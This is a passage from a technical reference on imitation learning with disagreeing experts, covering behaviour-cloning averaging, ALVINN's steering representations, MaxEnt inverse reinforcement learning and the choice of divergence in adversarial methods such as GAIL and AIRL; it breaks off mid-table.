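Minimising absolute error can give worse results when an action has several components, because it usually gives the median of each component separately. For example, three equal groups of drivers might approach an obstacle. One passes on the left at 20 km/h, another passes on the right at 40 km/h, and the third keeps straight and stops. The median steering angle is straight ahead and the median speed is 20 km/h, so the policy combines the third group's steering with the first group's speed and drives into the obstacle.

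Where absolute error does have a clear advantage is with a minority of bad data. In another experiment, Hudson and colleagues added 100 trajectories of random actions to 200 trajectories from an expert at Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The average reward from behaviour cloning fell from 631 to 10. Where both sets start from the same state, random actions centred on zero pull the mean a third of the way towards zero. If the expert always acts the same way in that state, the median doesn't move at all. (Hudson and colleagues did not test absolute error. Their remedy was an adversarial method.)

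### ALVINN and discrete steering directions

How to represent the output was already an engineering problem for ALVINN, a neural network that steered a converted Chevy van at Carnegie Mellon University. It learned by watching a person drive for about five minutes. *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance* (Pomerleau, 1992) compared three ways of representing the steering direction.

The simplest design had a single output unit, with −1 for a sharp left and 1 for a sharp right. Pomerleau saw that this could not express a choice, because if some features of the image indicate a hard left and others a hard right, they cancel and the network steers straight ahead. The second design had 30 units, one for each steering direction, and treated them as unrelated classes. The third also had 30 units but trained them to produce a smooth hill of activation around the correct direction. In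 *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau gives the target for a unit at distance *d* from that direction as exp(−*d*²/10).

On 66 test images, the single unit made 59% more steering error than the hill, and the separate classes made 34% more. The images came from an ordinary single-lane road with no forks, so these figures are not good evidence about averaging. Pomerleau attributes the single unit's poor result to its hidden units, which all became nearly identical detectors of whether the road was on the left or the right.

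As derived above, squared error produces an average, but with the hill as the target it averages activation patterns rather than directions. If half the drivers turn left and half turn right, the average is two hills of half the height, with almost nothing between them. Each hill has a standard deviation of √5, about 2.2 units, so by the rule for two equal Gaussians the peaks stay separate only if the directions are more than about 4.5 units apart. Two directions four units apart would produce one hill, with its top halfway between them.

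Pomerleau observed two peaks in the network's steering output at a real fork. Two roads were visible in the image, and each activated its own steering direction. Disagreement between drivers was probably not the cause, because the network had learned on a single-lane road.

To steer, the program had to choose one peak. Pomerleau's *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes finding the most active unit and taking the centre of the hill of activity around it. This method never steers between two separate peaks, but the program processed 25 images per second and chose again for each one. If the two peaks were nearly equal, the choice could change from one image to the next. Pomerleau reports that the resulting oscillation at forks, which Codevilla and colleagues also mention, could end with the van driving off the road.

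His remedy resembles the route commands that Codevilla and colleagues used 25 years later. The program compared the network's output with the closest single-peaked output. A sudden rise in the mismatch indicated an intersection, and a map module then supplied an instruction, such as "turn right", that determined which peak to follow. The van completed a 400-metre course with three intersections using this system.

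Modern policies with discrete actions usually output probabilities through a softmax, a function that turns a list of scores into positive numbers that add up to one. Minimising their usual loss, cross-entropy, amounts to minimising the forward KL, and a softmax is flexible enough to match the experts' proportions exactly. Bishop reaches the same conclusion for networks trained on class labels. Their output is still an average, but the average of a set of labels is the proportion in each class. If the lateral position were divided into bins, the policy would put half its probability on each side of the obstacle and almost none inside it. The loss doesn't depend on the order of the bins, so moving probability to a bin between the experts' choices would not reduce it.

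The programmer can still undo this when turning the probabilities into an action. Averaging the bins, weighted by their probabilities, gives 0, the centre of the obstacle. Choosing the most probable bin always gives an action on the majority's side. Only sampling preserves both routes, but it creates a different problem when there is more than one decision.

### Stitching at two successive forks

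Suppose a delivery van loads at one of two warehouses and then serves one of two customers. At the first fork, left leads to warehouse A and right leads to warehouse B. The roads then rejoin, and at a second fork, left leads to A's customer and right leads to B's. Half the experts turn left at both forks, and the other half turn right at both. The recorded state contains only the van's position.

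At each fork, half the experts turn left, so a softmax policy learns a probability of 0.5 for each turn. When it samples, its second choice is independent of its first:

| Route | Experts | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Left, left | 50% | 25% |
| Left, right | 0% | 25% |
| Right, left | 0% | 25% |
| Right, right | 50% | 50% × 50% = 25% |

Half the deliveries go to the wrong customer, although the policy exactly reproduces how often the experts take each action in each state. No policy with the same input could achieve a lower loss. Its loss is one bit at each of the two turns, but the experts' routes contain only one bit of uncertainty in total, because the first turn determines the second. With *n* such forks, the policy follows a single expert's route throughout with probability 2^(1−*n*), or 1 in 16 for five forks.

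Stitching occurs here because the roads rejoin. If the two warehouses led to second forks in different places, the van's position would reveal the first choice and the policy could learn the right continuation. Position also reveals earlier choices during a single manoeuvre. Suppose a car starts exactly on the centre line, 20 steps before the obstacle, and moves 0.05 left or right at each step. If it chose a side at random each time, it would get clear of the obstacle in only 1.2% of runs. But a policy that observes the car's position would soon stop choosing at random, because the demonstrations that passed through positions on the left mostly continued left.

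Including history in the policy's input supplies the missing information. Given the first turn, the correct second turn has probability 1, so the policy produces each of the two expert routes half the time. The history has to reach back to the first fork, so the last second of video would not help if the forks were a minute apart.

Predicting several actions at once also works, because the policy can then choose between whole sequences. A softmax over the four possible pairs of turns would give left-left and right-right a probability of 0.5 each, and the mixed pairs zero. Datres and colleagues note that a chunk of actions, executed without new observations in between, retains a dependence over time that separate state-action pairs lose. The van has to carry out the whole chunk, because if it predicts again before the second fork, it draws a new sequence and may switch routes. While it carries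 out the chunk, it can't react to a pedestrian who steps out.

A policy fitted by squared error still averages when it predicts a sequence of actions instead of a single one. If left is −1, right is +1, and the demonstrations are split evenly between (−1, −1) and (1, 1), the policy predicts (0, 0) and goes straight on at both forks. A softmax over every possible sequence is impractical, because 30 steering directions and ten steps give about 590 trillion sequences. This is one reason to use mixture or diffusion policies instead.

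### Compounding error is a different failure

Behaviour cloning can also fail when there is only one expert and one strategy. The training data cover only the states that the expert visited. A small mistake takes the car slightly outside those states, where the policy is less reliable and makes a larger mistake. The mistakes keep growing until the car leaves the road.

As a simple model, suppose a policy has a 0.1% chance of a mistake at each of 100 steps. If it recovers immediately, it spends an average of 0.1 steps in error. If it never recovers, a mistake leaves it in error for the rest of the run, and the average rises to about 4.9 steps. For small error rates, the average without recovery grows roughly with the square of the length of the run.

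Pomerleau recognised this problem early. A person who drives well stays near the centre of the lane, so the training data contain no examples of returning from the edge. Asking the driver to swerve would have been dangerous in traffic, and the network would also have learned to swerve. Instead, Pomerleau shifted and rotated each camera image to make 14 more, which showed the road as if the van were up to 1.25 metres to one side or pointing up to 6 degrees off course. He labelled each new image with a steering direction that would bring the van back to the driver's path.

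An engineer can tell compounding error from mode averaging by putting the car in a state that the experts visited and looking at the policy's first action. That action will be close to what an expert did if the problem is compounding error, but already wrong if the policy is averaging. More demonstrations from the same drivers generally reduce compounding error by making the initial mistakes smaller, but they don't fix averaging, because the policy only learns the same average more precisely.

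Recovery data can spread the conflict to positions that no demonstrator occupied. Suppose that in the driving illustration one group passes at −1 metre and the other at +1 metre. Shifting a left-hand driver's image one metre to the right produces a view from the centre, with an instruction to steer left. Shifting a right-hand driver's image one metre to the left produces the same view, with an instruction to steer right. A network trained by squared error would learn to go straight ahead from the centre.

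## Fitting one reward by maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning produces a reward that a planner can apply to roads no expert drove, whereas behaviour cloning produces a policy for roads like the recorded ones. When experts disagree, the distribution fitted by the maximum-entropy version (MaxEnt IRL) can give a lot of probability to trajectories that none of them chose. MaxEnt IRL looks like a natural choice for such experts because it gives every possible trajectory a probability. *Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving* (2022) uses it for a self-driving planner partly because different people act differently in the same situation.

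### From average features to a reward

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas et al., 2008) describes each trajectory τ by a list of numbers *f*(τ), its features. For a driver's route, these might be the miles of motorway and the number of left turns. The reward is a weighted sum of the features, θ·*f*(τ), and the task is to find the weights θ.

Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng had earlier proposed finding behaviour whose average features equal the experts' average, $\bar f$. Because the reward is linear in the features, such behaviour gets the same average reward as the experts, whatever the true weights are. But many distributions over trajectories have the same average features. Ziebart and colleagues choose the one with the highest entropy, because it adds no preference between trajectories beyond what matching $\bar f$ requires.

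This is a constrained maximisation. With multipliers θ for the feature averages and α for the total probability, the quantity to maximise is

$$-\sum_\tau P(\tau)\log P(\tau)+\theta\cdot\Big(\sum_\tau P(\tau)f(\tau)-\bar f\Big)-\alpha\Big(\sum_\tau P(\tau)-1\Big).$$

Setting the derivative with respect to each *P*(τ) to zero gives log *P*(τ) = θ·*f*(τ) − 1 − α, and therefore

$$P(\tau\mid\theta)=\frac{e^{\theta\cdot f(\tau)}}{Z(\theta)},\qquad Z(\theta)=\sum_{\tau'}e^{\theta\cdot f(\tau')} .$$

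The multipliers θ are the reward weights. Two trajectories with equal rewards have equal probabilities, and each extra unit of reward makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as likely.

The same weights maximise the average log-likelihood of the demonstrations, which is

$$L(\theta)=\theta\cdot\bar f-\log Z(\theta),\qquad \nabla L(\theta)=\bar f-\sum_\tau P(\tau\mid\theta)\,f(\tau).$$

The gradient is the experts' average features minus the average that the model predicts. If the experts drive more motorway miles than predicted, the weight on motorway miles goes up. The second derivative of *L* is minus the covariance matrix of the features, so *L* is concave and gradient ascent can't get stuck in a poor local optimum. (All this assumes that actions have predictable results. For random outcomes, Ziebart and colleagues use an approximation.)

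The demonstrations affect *L* only through $\bar f$. Suppose speed is the only feature, and one expert always drives at 40 km/h and another always at 80. Their average speed is the same as that of a third expert who always drives at 60. The fit therefore returns the same reward for the pair as for the third expert, and more demonstrations of the same kind wouldn't change that.

### A middle route that nobody took

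Consider an illustration, built for this reference, with three routes to the same destination. Route A takes 10 minutes and has a risk of 4 on some arbitrary scale. Route B takes 20 minutes and has no risk. Route M takes 15 minutes with a risk of 2, exactly halfway between A and B on both features. Its reward is then also halfway between theirs, and since probabilities are exponentials of rewards, its probability is the geometric mean:

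$$P(M)=\sqrt{P(A)\,P(B)} .$$

Let a share *w* of the experts take A and the rest take B, so that nobody takes M. A trip on M counts towards the averages as half a trip on A and half a trip on B. Matching the experts' features therefore requires *P*(*A*) + ½*P*(*M*) = *w* and *P*(*B*) + ½*P*(*M*) = 1 − *w*. Substituting these into the geometric mean and solving gives

$$P(M)=\frac{\sqrt{1+12\,w(1-w)}-1}{3}.$$

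| Experts on A / on B | Fitted A | Fitted M | Fitted B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 80% / 20% | 68% | 24% | 8% |
| 95% / 5% | 91% | 8% | 1% |

When 80% of the experts take route A and 20% take route B, the model gives the unused route three times the probability of B. It also overstates the preference for A, making A about eight times as likely as B when the experts chose it four times as often.

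More intermediate routes make the problem worse. With eight intermediate routes evenly spaced between A and B, fitting a 50/50 pool would give all ten routes equal probability, so 80% of the model's trips would follow routes that nobody took. The opposite error occurs with only A, M and B if the expert always took M. The fit would again give each route a probability of one third, so the model would take an extreme route on two trips out of three, although the expert never did.

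As with the Gaussian policy, the forward KL leads to averaging here because the model is restricted. It can only choose among distributions of the form exp(θ·*f*)/*Z*. With these features, that family doesn't contain a distribution with two popular routes and an unpopular one halfway between them. (Stitching has the same origin. If the features record only single turns, the delivery van's four combinations of turns each get 25%.)

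For the car at the obstacle, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning with the lateral position *x* and its square as features fits the same wide Gaussian as behaviour cloning, because that is the highest-entropy distribution that matches the experts' average features, 0 and 1.01. The corresponding reward, −*x*²/2.02, is highest in the middle of the obstacle.

### A compromise better than the average

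Now replace M with a route C that takes 14 minutes and has a risk of 1.8. C is better on both features than the average of A and B, as real compromises often are.

Unconstrained fitting does the opposite. The 50/50 pool still averages 15 minutes and a risk of 2. Since C does not lie on the line between A and B, the only mixture of the three routes with these averages is half A, half B and no C. Zero probability is impossible with finite weights, so the fit can only approach it. To keep A and B equally likely, the weight on risk must be 2.5 times the weight on time, *t*. The reward of C then exceeds that of A by

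$$4t-2.2\times2.5\,t=-1.5\,t .$$

The probability of C approaches zero only as *t* goes to positive infinity. Reducing it to 1% requires a reward of about 2.6 per minute of travel and 6.5 per unit of risk, which would mean that drivers prefer slower and more dangerous routes. With these weights, a new 40-minute route with a risk of 10 would have a reward of 169, compared with 52 for A and B, and the model would predict that drivers take it on practically every trip.

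An engineer could rule this out by requiring both weights to be zero or negative. With zero weights, all three routes are equally likely, and the average time is 14.67 minutes and the average risk 1.93. The experts' averages are slightly higher on both, so the gradient at zero points towards positive weights. Because *L* is concave, zero weights are therefore the best allowed fit, and C gets a probability of one third. *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses a milder remedy, which is to penalise large weights. In this illustration, the penalty would keep the weights finite but leave both positive.

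Neither result describes the experts' preferences well. Suppose that the drivers on A would accept one extra minute to avoid a unit of risk, and the drivers on B would accept four. Each route then has a cost in minutes:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers on A | 14 | 20 | 15.8 |
| Drivers on B | 26 | 20 | 21.2 |

C is a close second for both groups, while each group finds the other's route much worse than its own. A planner that used the average exchange rate, 2.5 minutes per unit of risk, would choose C, because its weighted total of time and risk is 18.5, against 20 for both A and B. So giving probability to C is a mistake in a forecast of what these drivers will do, but C may be a good choice for a car they share. The position in the middle of the obstacle, by contrast, is a bad choice even as a compromise. The pooled fit can't distinguish the two cases, because the experts' averages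 contain no information about how much either group would dislike a route it didn't take.

### Features that exclude the middle

If route M were blocked by an obstacle, adding a feature that equals 1 for a route that hits the obstacle and 0 otherwise would solve the problem. The experts' average for this feature is 0, so the fit lowers its weight without limit, the probability of M goes to zero, and the probabilities of A and B match their proportions in the data. A fixed penalty works almost as well. *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* sets the weight on collisions to −10 instead of learning it. With that weight and a 50/50 pool, the model would take M about once in 44,000 trips.

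Adding an obstacle feature stops the crashes, but the fitted distribution of the car's lateral position is now a Gaussian with a hole in the middle, with the highest density right at the obstacle's edges. About 72% of runs fall in the bands the experts used, up from 39%. Another 17% pass within 0.1 of the obstacle, and 11% swerve wider than 1.4.

Adding the fourth power of the position to *x* and *x*² works better, even without an obstacle feature. The fitted reward is then approximately

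$$-12.7\,(x^2-1.03)^2,$$

which has a peak on each side of the road and a deep valley between them. The car crashes in about 1 run in 10,000, and the spread around each peak is close to the experts' 0.1. So a single reward can represent two strategies, and a "linear" reward only has to be linear in its features. Averaging comes from features for which the middle looks like a blend of the two sides.

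The list of candidate trajectories can have the same effect as a feature. The sum *Z*(θ) is rarely computable for continuous driving, so *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* approximates it with about 30 generated trajectories per scene. Each ends in the current lane or an adjacent one, at a speed within 5 m/s of the current speed. No candidate ends between two lanes, so the model cannot average a lane change with staying in lane. It can still average speeds, because the candidates' final speeds are only 1 m/s apart.

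### Neural rewards

Instead of choosing features by hand, an engineer can replace the weighted sum with a neural network. Fahad, Chen and Guo, in *Learning How Pedestrians Navigate*, fit such a reward to a large public set of pedestrian trajectories. If the network assigns the reward $r_\phi(\tau)$, the gradient becomes

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\nabla_\phi r_\phi(\tau_i)-\sum_\tau P(\tau\mid\phi)\,\nabla_\phi r_\phi(\tau),$$

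where the τ*ᵢ* are the *N* demonstrations. Training raises the reward of what the experts did and lowers the reward of whatever the model currently considers likely. If the model gives M one third of the probability and nobody took M, its reward falls.

With unlimited data, a network that could give any reward to any trajectory would learn the logarithm of the experts' probabilities, plus a constant. It would reproduce two groups in their exact proportions and distinguish the extreme pair of drivers from the moderate one. In practice, networks are more restricted. When the last layer is a weighted sum, the best fit still matches feature averages, but the network learns those features. Training can produce a feature that separates the middle route from the others if the inputs contain the necessary information. Many networks also score one state at a time and add up the scores. Such a network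 can't give a low reward to a mismatched pair of turns if the state doesn't record the first turn.

### Passing pedestrians on the left or right

People who meet in a corridor choose a side as well as a speed and a distance. In *Socially Compliant Mobile Robot Navigation via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kretzschmar, Spies and colleagues model the choice of side separately. Each trajectory in their model describes the movements of everyone in an encounter. Two trajectories belong to the same class if one can be continuously changed into the other without a collision. Passing on the left and passing on the right belong to different classes, because changing one continuously into the other would require the people to pass through each other.

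The model has two levels. A MaxEnt distribution over the classes gives the probability of each combination of sides. Within each class, a second MaxEnt distribution describes the details of the trajectories, with features for travel time, speed, acceleration, and distance from people and obstacles. Kretzschmar and colleagues estimate the average features by drawing random trajectories inside one class at a time, so their sampler never has to cross the improbable region where people collide.

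When two people pass each other in an otherwise empty corridor, their paths fall into only two classes, passing on the right and passing on the left. One feature measures the angle through which each person turns around the other, which is positive on the right and negative on the left. A single weight on this angle can reproduce any ratio of right to left passes, because there is no third class halfway between them.

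When a robot meets two pedestrians, walking between them is again a halfway class, between passing both on the left and passing both on the right. The feature adds up the angles for all pairs, so passing both people on the right gives two positive angles, passing both on the left gives two negative ones, and walking between them gives one of each, which roughly cancel. If half the demonstrators passed both people on the right and half passed both on the left, this feature alone would give walking between them a probability of about one third. Kretzschmar and colleagues also include a feature that counts how many groups an agent walks through. Like the obstacle feature, it allows the fit to exclude walking between them, provided the robot recognises that the two people are together. A third feature, the cost of the best trajectory in each class, can help when the gap is narrow.

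The weights for speed and distance are the same in every class. For the drivers who disagree about cyclists, the model would predict each side in the right proportion but fit one preference for distance to both groups.

Kretzschmar and colleagues fitted the model to 81 encounters between four people in a laboratory and 71 in a hotel entrance. Ten people watched animations and judged whether each showed real pedestrians. They accepted 79% of the real recordings and 68% of the model's trajectories, but only 35% of those from the social forces model, an older method that treats pedestrians as particles that repel one another. This is good evidence that individual trajectories looked natural, but weaker evidence that the model covers every strategy, because a judge who watches one animation at a time can't notice that a strategy is missing.

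### Sampling from the reward or maximising it

A MaxEnt model predicts how often experts take each route, but many systems use only the trajectory with the highest reward. The robotic wheelchair that Kretzschmar and colleagues tested follows the most likely trajectory in the most likely class, replanning five times a second, because sampling was too slow to run during navigation. If the fitted model gives going right a 60% probability in some situation, the wheelchair goes right every time, as long as the people around it cooperate. In one test, a pedestrian insisted on the side that the wheelchair had planned to use, and the wheelchair changed sides.

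In the first route illustration, maximising the fitted reward turns averaging into collapse onto a single route. M's reward is halfway between those of A and B, so M can never be better than both. With the 80/20 pool, the planner always takes A. With the 50/50 pool, all three routes tie, and an arbitrary tie-breaking rule could send every trip down M.

For the car at the obstacle, whether maximising the reward is safe depends on the features. With *x* and *x*², the reward peaks at 0, so a planner that maximises it crashes every time, while one that samples crashes 38% of the time. With *x*⁴ included, the reward has two peaks, and maximising it is safe because the car drives to one of them.

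Some methods also maximise the reward during training. Xu, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Energy-Based Continuous Inverse Optimal Control*, consider replacing the sampled trajectories with optimised ones, because efficient optimisers are often available. The gradient then compares the experts' average features with those of one best trajectory. In the 50/50 pool, only M's features equal the average. If the weights start at zero and the tie-breaking rule returns M, the gradient is zero and training stops there. Without M, neither A nor B would match the average, and the weights would keep moving back and forth.

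An earlier method by Kuderer and colleagues provides evidence that this shortcut can do harm. It estimated the average features only at the peaks of the distribution. According to Kretzschmar and colleagues, the method underestimates the features of imperfect human movement and favours very unlikely combinations of sides. The judges accepted 40% of its trajectories as human, compared with 68% for the newer method.

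### New options

A reward is useful mainly because a planner can apply it to choices that the experts never faced, but pooled data may say little about those choices. Suppose that C did not exist when the engineer recorded the 50/50 pool, so that the model only had to choose between A and B. Any weights that make A and B equally attractive fit perfectly. This leaves the probability of C undetermined once it opens:

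| Weight per minute | Weight per unit of risk | Probability of C |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −2.5 | 69% |
| 0 | 0 | 33% |
| 1 | 2.5 | 10% |

More data from the old road network could not show which of these rows is correct. An engineer could rule out the last row by assuming that drivers don't enjoy risk. Choosing between the other two requires observing trips with different times and risks, or asking the drivers.

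The number of routes also affects the probabilities. With zero weights, opening a second road identical to M would raise the total probability of the middle from one third to one half, though nobody's preferences had changed. Ziebart and colleagues present equal probability for equally good paths as an advantage over models that normalise at each action, where a path's probability also depends on the number of branches at each junction along it. They give an example in which such a model assigns 50%, 25% and 25% to three equally good paths. Their rule avoids this bias but depends on what counts as a separate path.

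*Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* fits a reward that only has to rank generated candidates. The paper warns that further investigation is needed into whether this reward would also work in ordinary reinforcement learning, where a policy is free to search for any behaviour.

### Local approximation around each demonstration

Computing *Z*(θ) exactly requires a comparison with every alternative trajectory, and the cost grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, avoid the comparison by approximating the reward near each demonstration with a quadratic function. For a single action, let *g* be the slope of the reward at the demonstrated action and *H* its curvature, which has to be negative. The approximate log-likelihood is

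$$\log P\approx\frac{g^2}{2H}+\tfrac12\log(-H)-\tfrac12\log 2\pi .$$

It is high when the demonstration lies at the top (*g* = 0) of a steep peak (a large −*H*). The formula has no term for other routes.

This suits experts who share an aim but differ in habit. Levine and Koltun give the example of a driver who takes every turn perfectly on a route that isn't the best one. Ordinary MaxEnt IRL would treat each trip as evidence against the better route. The local method learns only that small deviations from the chosen route would be worse. In a simulated navigation task, it converged to the correct policy from examples that were only locally optimal, while MaxEnt IRL did not, however many examples it had. (MaxEnt IRL also had to divide the space into a grid, which introduced errors of its own.)

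Applied to the pooled drivers, the approximation allows peaks at both −1 and +1 if the features can produce them, but it doesn't determine their relative heights. Raising the entire left-hand peak by 5 changes neither the slope nor the curvature at any demonstration, so the score stays the same. A planner that maximises the reward would then always go left, and one that samples would go left about 148 times as often as right. A higher peak inside the obstacle wouldn't change the score either, because there are no demonstrations there. Levine and Koltun acknowledge that their method doesn't use the extra information in globally optimal examples.

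It also does not fix averaging caused by poor features. With only *x* and *x*² as features, the reward is a parabola, so the quadratic approximation is exact. The fit is again the Gaussian centred on the obstacle.

### Pooled rewards compared with separate ones

In the original application of MaxEnt IRL, Ziebart and colleagues fitted one "collective" reward to 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, using GPS records of more than 100,000 miles. On 7,403 held-out trips, the predicted route covered at least 90% of the actual one in 53% of cases, compared with 43% for a model that predicts the fastest route. The shared reward was clearly useful, but they fitted no separate rewards, so we can't tell how many of the remaining errors came from differences between drivers.

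*Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* makes that comparison with 100 vehicles on a Los Angeles highway, US 101. It cuts each vehicle's trip into 50 five-second pieces, fits a reward to 35 of them and tests it on the other 15. A pooled reward, fitted to 150 pieces from 20 vehicles, faces the same tests. The error is the distance between the car's actual position after five seconds and the nearest of the three most likely predictions:

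| Model | Average error |
|---|---|
| One reward per driver | 2.07 m |
| One pooled reward | 2.68 m |
| Car-following and lane-change rules | 4.50 m |
| Constant velocity | 4.99 m |

The difference between pooled and individual rewards is statistically significant, but the test design gives the individual ones an advantage. A trip lasts only 50 to 70 seconds, so 50 five-second pieces have to overlap, and most test pieces share several seconds with pieces used for training. An individual reward could therefore do well partly by fitting the traffic around one car at one moment. When a forecast replaced the recorded movements of the surrounding cars, the error rose by 0.04 m for the pooled reward and by 0.25 m for the individual rewards, though the individual rewards remained more accurate.

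The pooled model still keeps most of the improvement over the simple rules, which suggests that these drivers had a lot in common. The experiment can't show how often the pooled model averages, because an error of 2.68 m could come from choosing the wrong lane, from choosing a speed between those of two groups of drivers, or from neither. Accepting the best of three predictions also hides cases in which the most likely one was a blend.

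Levine and Koltun fitted separate rewards to three deliberately different styles of driving in a simulator. The reward for an aggressive driver, who cut in front of other cars, was high ahead of those cars, and the reward for a tailgater was high behind them. Planned paths for the aggressive style averaged 158.1 km/h, compared with 158.2 km/h for the human driver. The tailgater was harder to imitate, with planned paths averaging 97.5 km/h compared with the human's 115.3 km/h. They did not try fitting one reward to the pooled demonstrations, but a reward linear in speed would have had to match an average speed that neither of these two styles produced.

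Neural networks don't remove the problem. Chen, Paleja and colleagues (2020), in *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation*, generated demonstrations of 20 ways to balance a pole on a moving cart and two ways for a one-legged robot to move forward. They fitted a pooled neural reward with AIRL, the adversarial descendant of MaxEnt IRL, and compared it with the true reward for the task. They also fitted their own model, which adds a reward for each labelled strategy to a reward that all strategies share:

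| Correlation with the true task reward | Pooled reward | Shared part of the combined reward |
|---|---|---|
| Pole balancing, 20 strategies | 0.51 | 0.998 |
| One-legged robot, 2 strategies | 0.89 | 0.943 |

According to Chen and colleagues, the pooled reward overfitted some strategies and misjudged trajectories that used the others, which is closer to collapse than to averaging. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pooling, because their model also received the strategy labels. Even a reward that reproduced the pooled behaviour perfectly might correlate poorly with the task reward. If most demonstrators leaned the pole to the left, the reward would have to favour leaning left, although this is irrelevant to keeping the pole up.

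Fitting each strategy separately also gave less accurate rewards. When Chen and colleagues trained AIRL on one pole-balancing strategy at a time, its rewards had an average correlation of 0.64 with the true strategy preferences, compared with 0.78 for the model with a shared part. The difference only just reached statistical significance in a one-sided test. A separate fit has less data, and demonstrations of a single strategy don't show which parts of the behaviour serve the task and which are a matter of style.

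## Choosing a divergence: covering all modes or keeping one

Behaviour cloning and MaxEnt IRL both minimise the forward KL, and in the driving illustration both averaged the two routes when the model was too restricted to represent them separately. An engineer who can't make the model more flexible can still choose a different divergence. That choice determines whether the policy produces actions that no expert took or drops some of the experts' strategies, though it doesn't remove the misfit.

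### The cost of inventing and the cost of omitting

Ke and colleagues treat the forward KL, the reverse KL and the Jensen-Shannon divergence as members of one family, the f-divergences. With *p* for the experts and *q* for the learner, each member averages a function of the ratio *u* = *p*/*q* over the learner's behaviour:

$$D_f=\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[f(u)\big],$$

where *f* is a convex function with *f*(1) = 0.

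Two extreme values of this ratio explain most of the differences. If the learner does something the experts never do, the ratio is 0, and each unit of probability the learner puts there adds *f*(0) to the divergence. If the learner never does something the experts do, the ratio is infinite, and each unit of omitted expert probability adds the limit of *f*(*u*)/*u* as *u* grows.

| Divergence | *f*(*u*) | Cost of inventing, per unit | Cost of omitting, per unit |
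|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | *u* log *u* | 0 | infinite |
| Reverse KL | −log *u* | infinite | 0 |
| Jensen-Shannon | ½[*u* log *u* − (*u* + 1) log((*u* + 1)/2)] | 0.35 | 0.35 |

Behaviour that the experts and the learner share also adds to the total, because a learner that assigns more probability to one behaviour has less left for the others.

### Actions or state-action frequencies

Imitation methods also differ in what they compare. Adversarial methods compare state-action frequencies, meaning how often a policy is in a given state and takes a given action there when it runs from the start. Ghasemipour and colleagues built FAIRL, a forward-KL version of AIRL, to separate the effect of what a method compares from the effect of the divergence:

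| Method | What it compares | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| BC | actions, given the experts' states | forward KL |
| FAIRL | state-action frequencies | forward KL |
| GAIL | state-action frequencies | Jensen-Shannon |
| AIRL | state-action frequencies | reverse KL |

Write ρ for frequencies and π for policies, with a subscript *E* for the experts. The forward KL then splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho_E(s,a)\,\|\,\rho_\pi(s,a))=\mathrm{KL}(\rho_E(s)\,\|\,\rho_\pi(s))+\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_E}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_E(a|s)\,\|\,\pi(a|s)).$$

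The last term is the BC objective. FAIRL minimises the whole sum, so it also penalises a policy that fails to reach the states where the experts spent their time.

AIRL and FAIRL both alternate between training a classifier and training the policy. The classifier estimates the probability *D* that a state-action pair came from an expert. For an ideal classifier,

$$h=\log\frac{D}{1-D}=\log\frac{\rho_E(s,a)}{\rho_\pi(s,a)} .$$

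AIRL uses *h* = log(ρ_E/ρ_π) as the policy's reward. The average of *h* over the learner's behaviour is −KL(ρ_π ‖ ρ_E), so a higher average reward means a lower reverse KL. FAIRL changes the reward to −*h*e^*h*. Because e^*h* equals ρ_E/ρ_π, averaging this reward over the learner's behaviour is the same as averaging −*h* over the experts' behaviour, which gives −KL(ρ_E ‖ ρ_π).

When the learner does something 148 times as often as the experts (*h* = −5), AIRL's reward is −5 and FAIRL's is about 0.03. A FAIRL policy that drives into the obstacle therefore gets almost no direct signal that this is wrong. When the experts do something 7.4 times as often as the learner (*h* = 2), AIRL's reward is 2 and FAIRL's is −14.8, which penalises behaviour the learner should show more often. Ghasemipour and colleagues interpret the net effect as covering the experts' behaviour from the outside inwards.

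AIRL is based on MaxEnt IRL, but according to Arenz and Neumann, the two methods' gradients are guaranteed to agree only when the policy matches the experts exactly. AIRL with a restricted policy is therefore not simply MaxEnt IRL with a neural reward.

Comparing state-action frequencies can also miss differences between whole trajectories. Ke and colleagues prove that the divergence between state-action frequencies is never larger than the divergence between whole trajectories. It can be much smaller, as in the example of the delivery van at two successive forks. A policy that turns left half the time at each fork has exactly the experts' state-action frequencies, so all three divergences are zero, although half its deliveries go to the wrong customer. Measured over whole routes, the forward KL is 0.69 and the reverse KL is infinite, because no expert drove the mixed routes. Minimising the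 reverse KL over routes would select a policy that always serves the same customer from the correct warehouse. Minimising it over state-action pairs, as AIRL does, allows the policy to stitch together parts of different experts' routes.

### A choice among three actions

Ke and colleagues isolate the effect of the divergence in a problem with one state and three actions, *a*, *b* and *c*. The expert takes *a* and *b* half the time each and never takes *c*. Actions *a* and *b* can be read as the two ways around the obstacle, and *c* as a crash. The learner is limited to three kinds of policy, which are taking *a* every time, taking *b* every time, or mixing *a*, *b* and *c* with probabilities *e*, *e* and 1 − 2*e*. None of these policies matches the expert unless *e* is exactly 0.5.

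Always taking *a* has an infinite forward KL, because it omits *b*. For the mixed policy the forward KL is

$$\tfrac12\log\frac{0.5}{e}+\tfrac12\log\frac{0.5}{e}=-\log(2e),$$

which is finite for any positive *e*. The reverse KL gives the opposite ranking. Always taking *a* costs log 2, or 0.69, while the mixed policy costs infinitely much because it sometimes takes *c*.

Under the Jensen-Shannon divergence both policies have finite costs, and the better one depends on *e*:

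| *e* | Share of *c* | Forward KL, mixed | Jensen-Shannon, mixed | Jensen-Shannon, always *a* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 20% | 0.223 | 0.075 | 0.216 |
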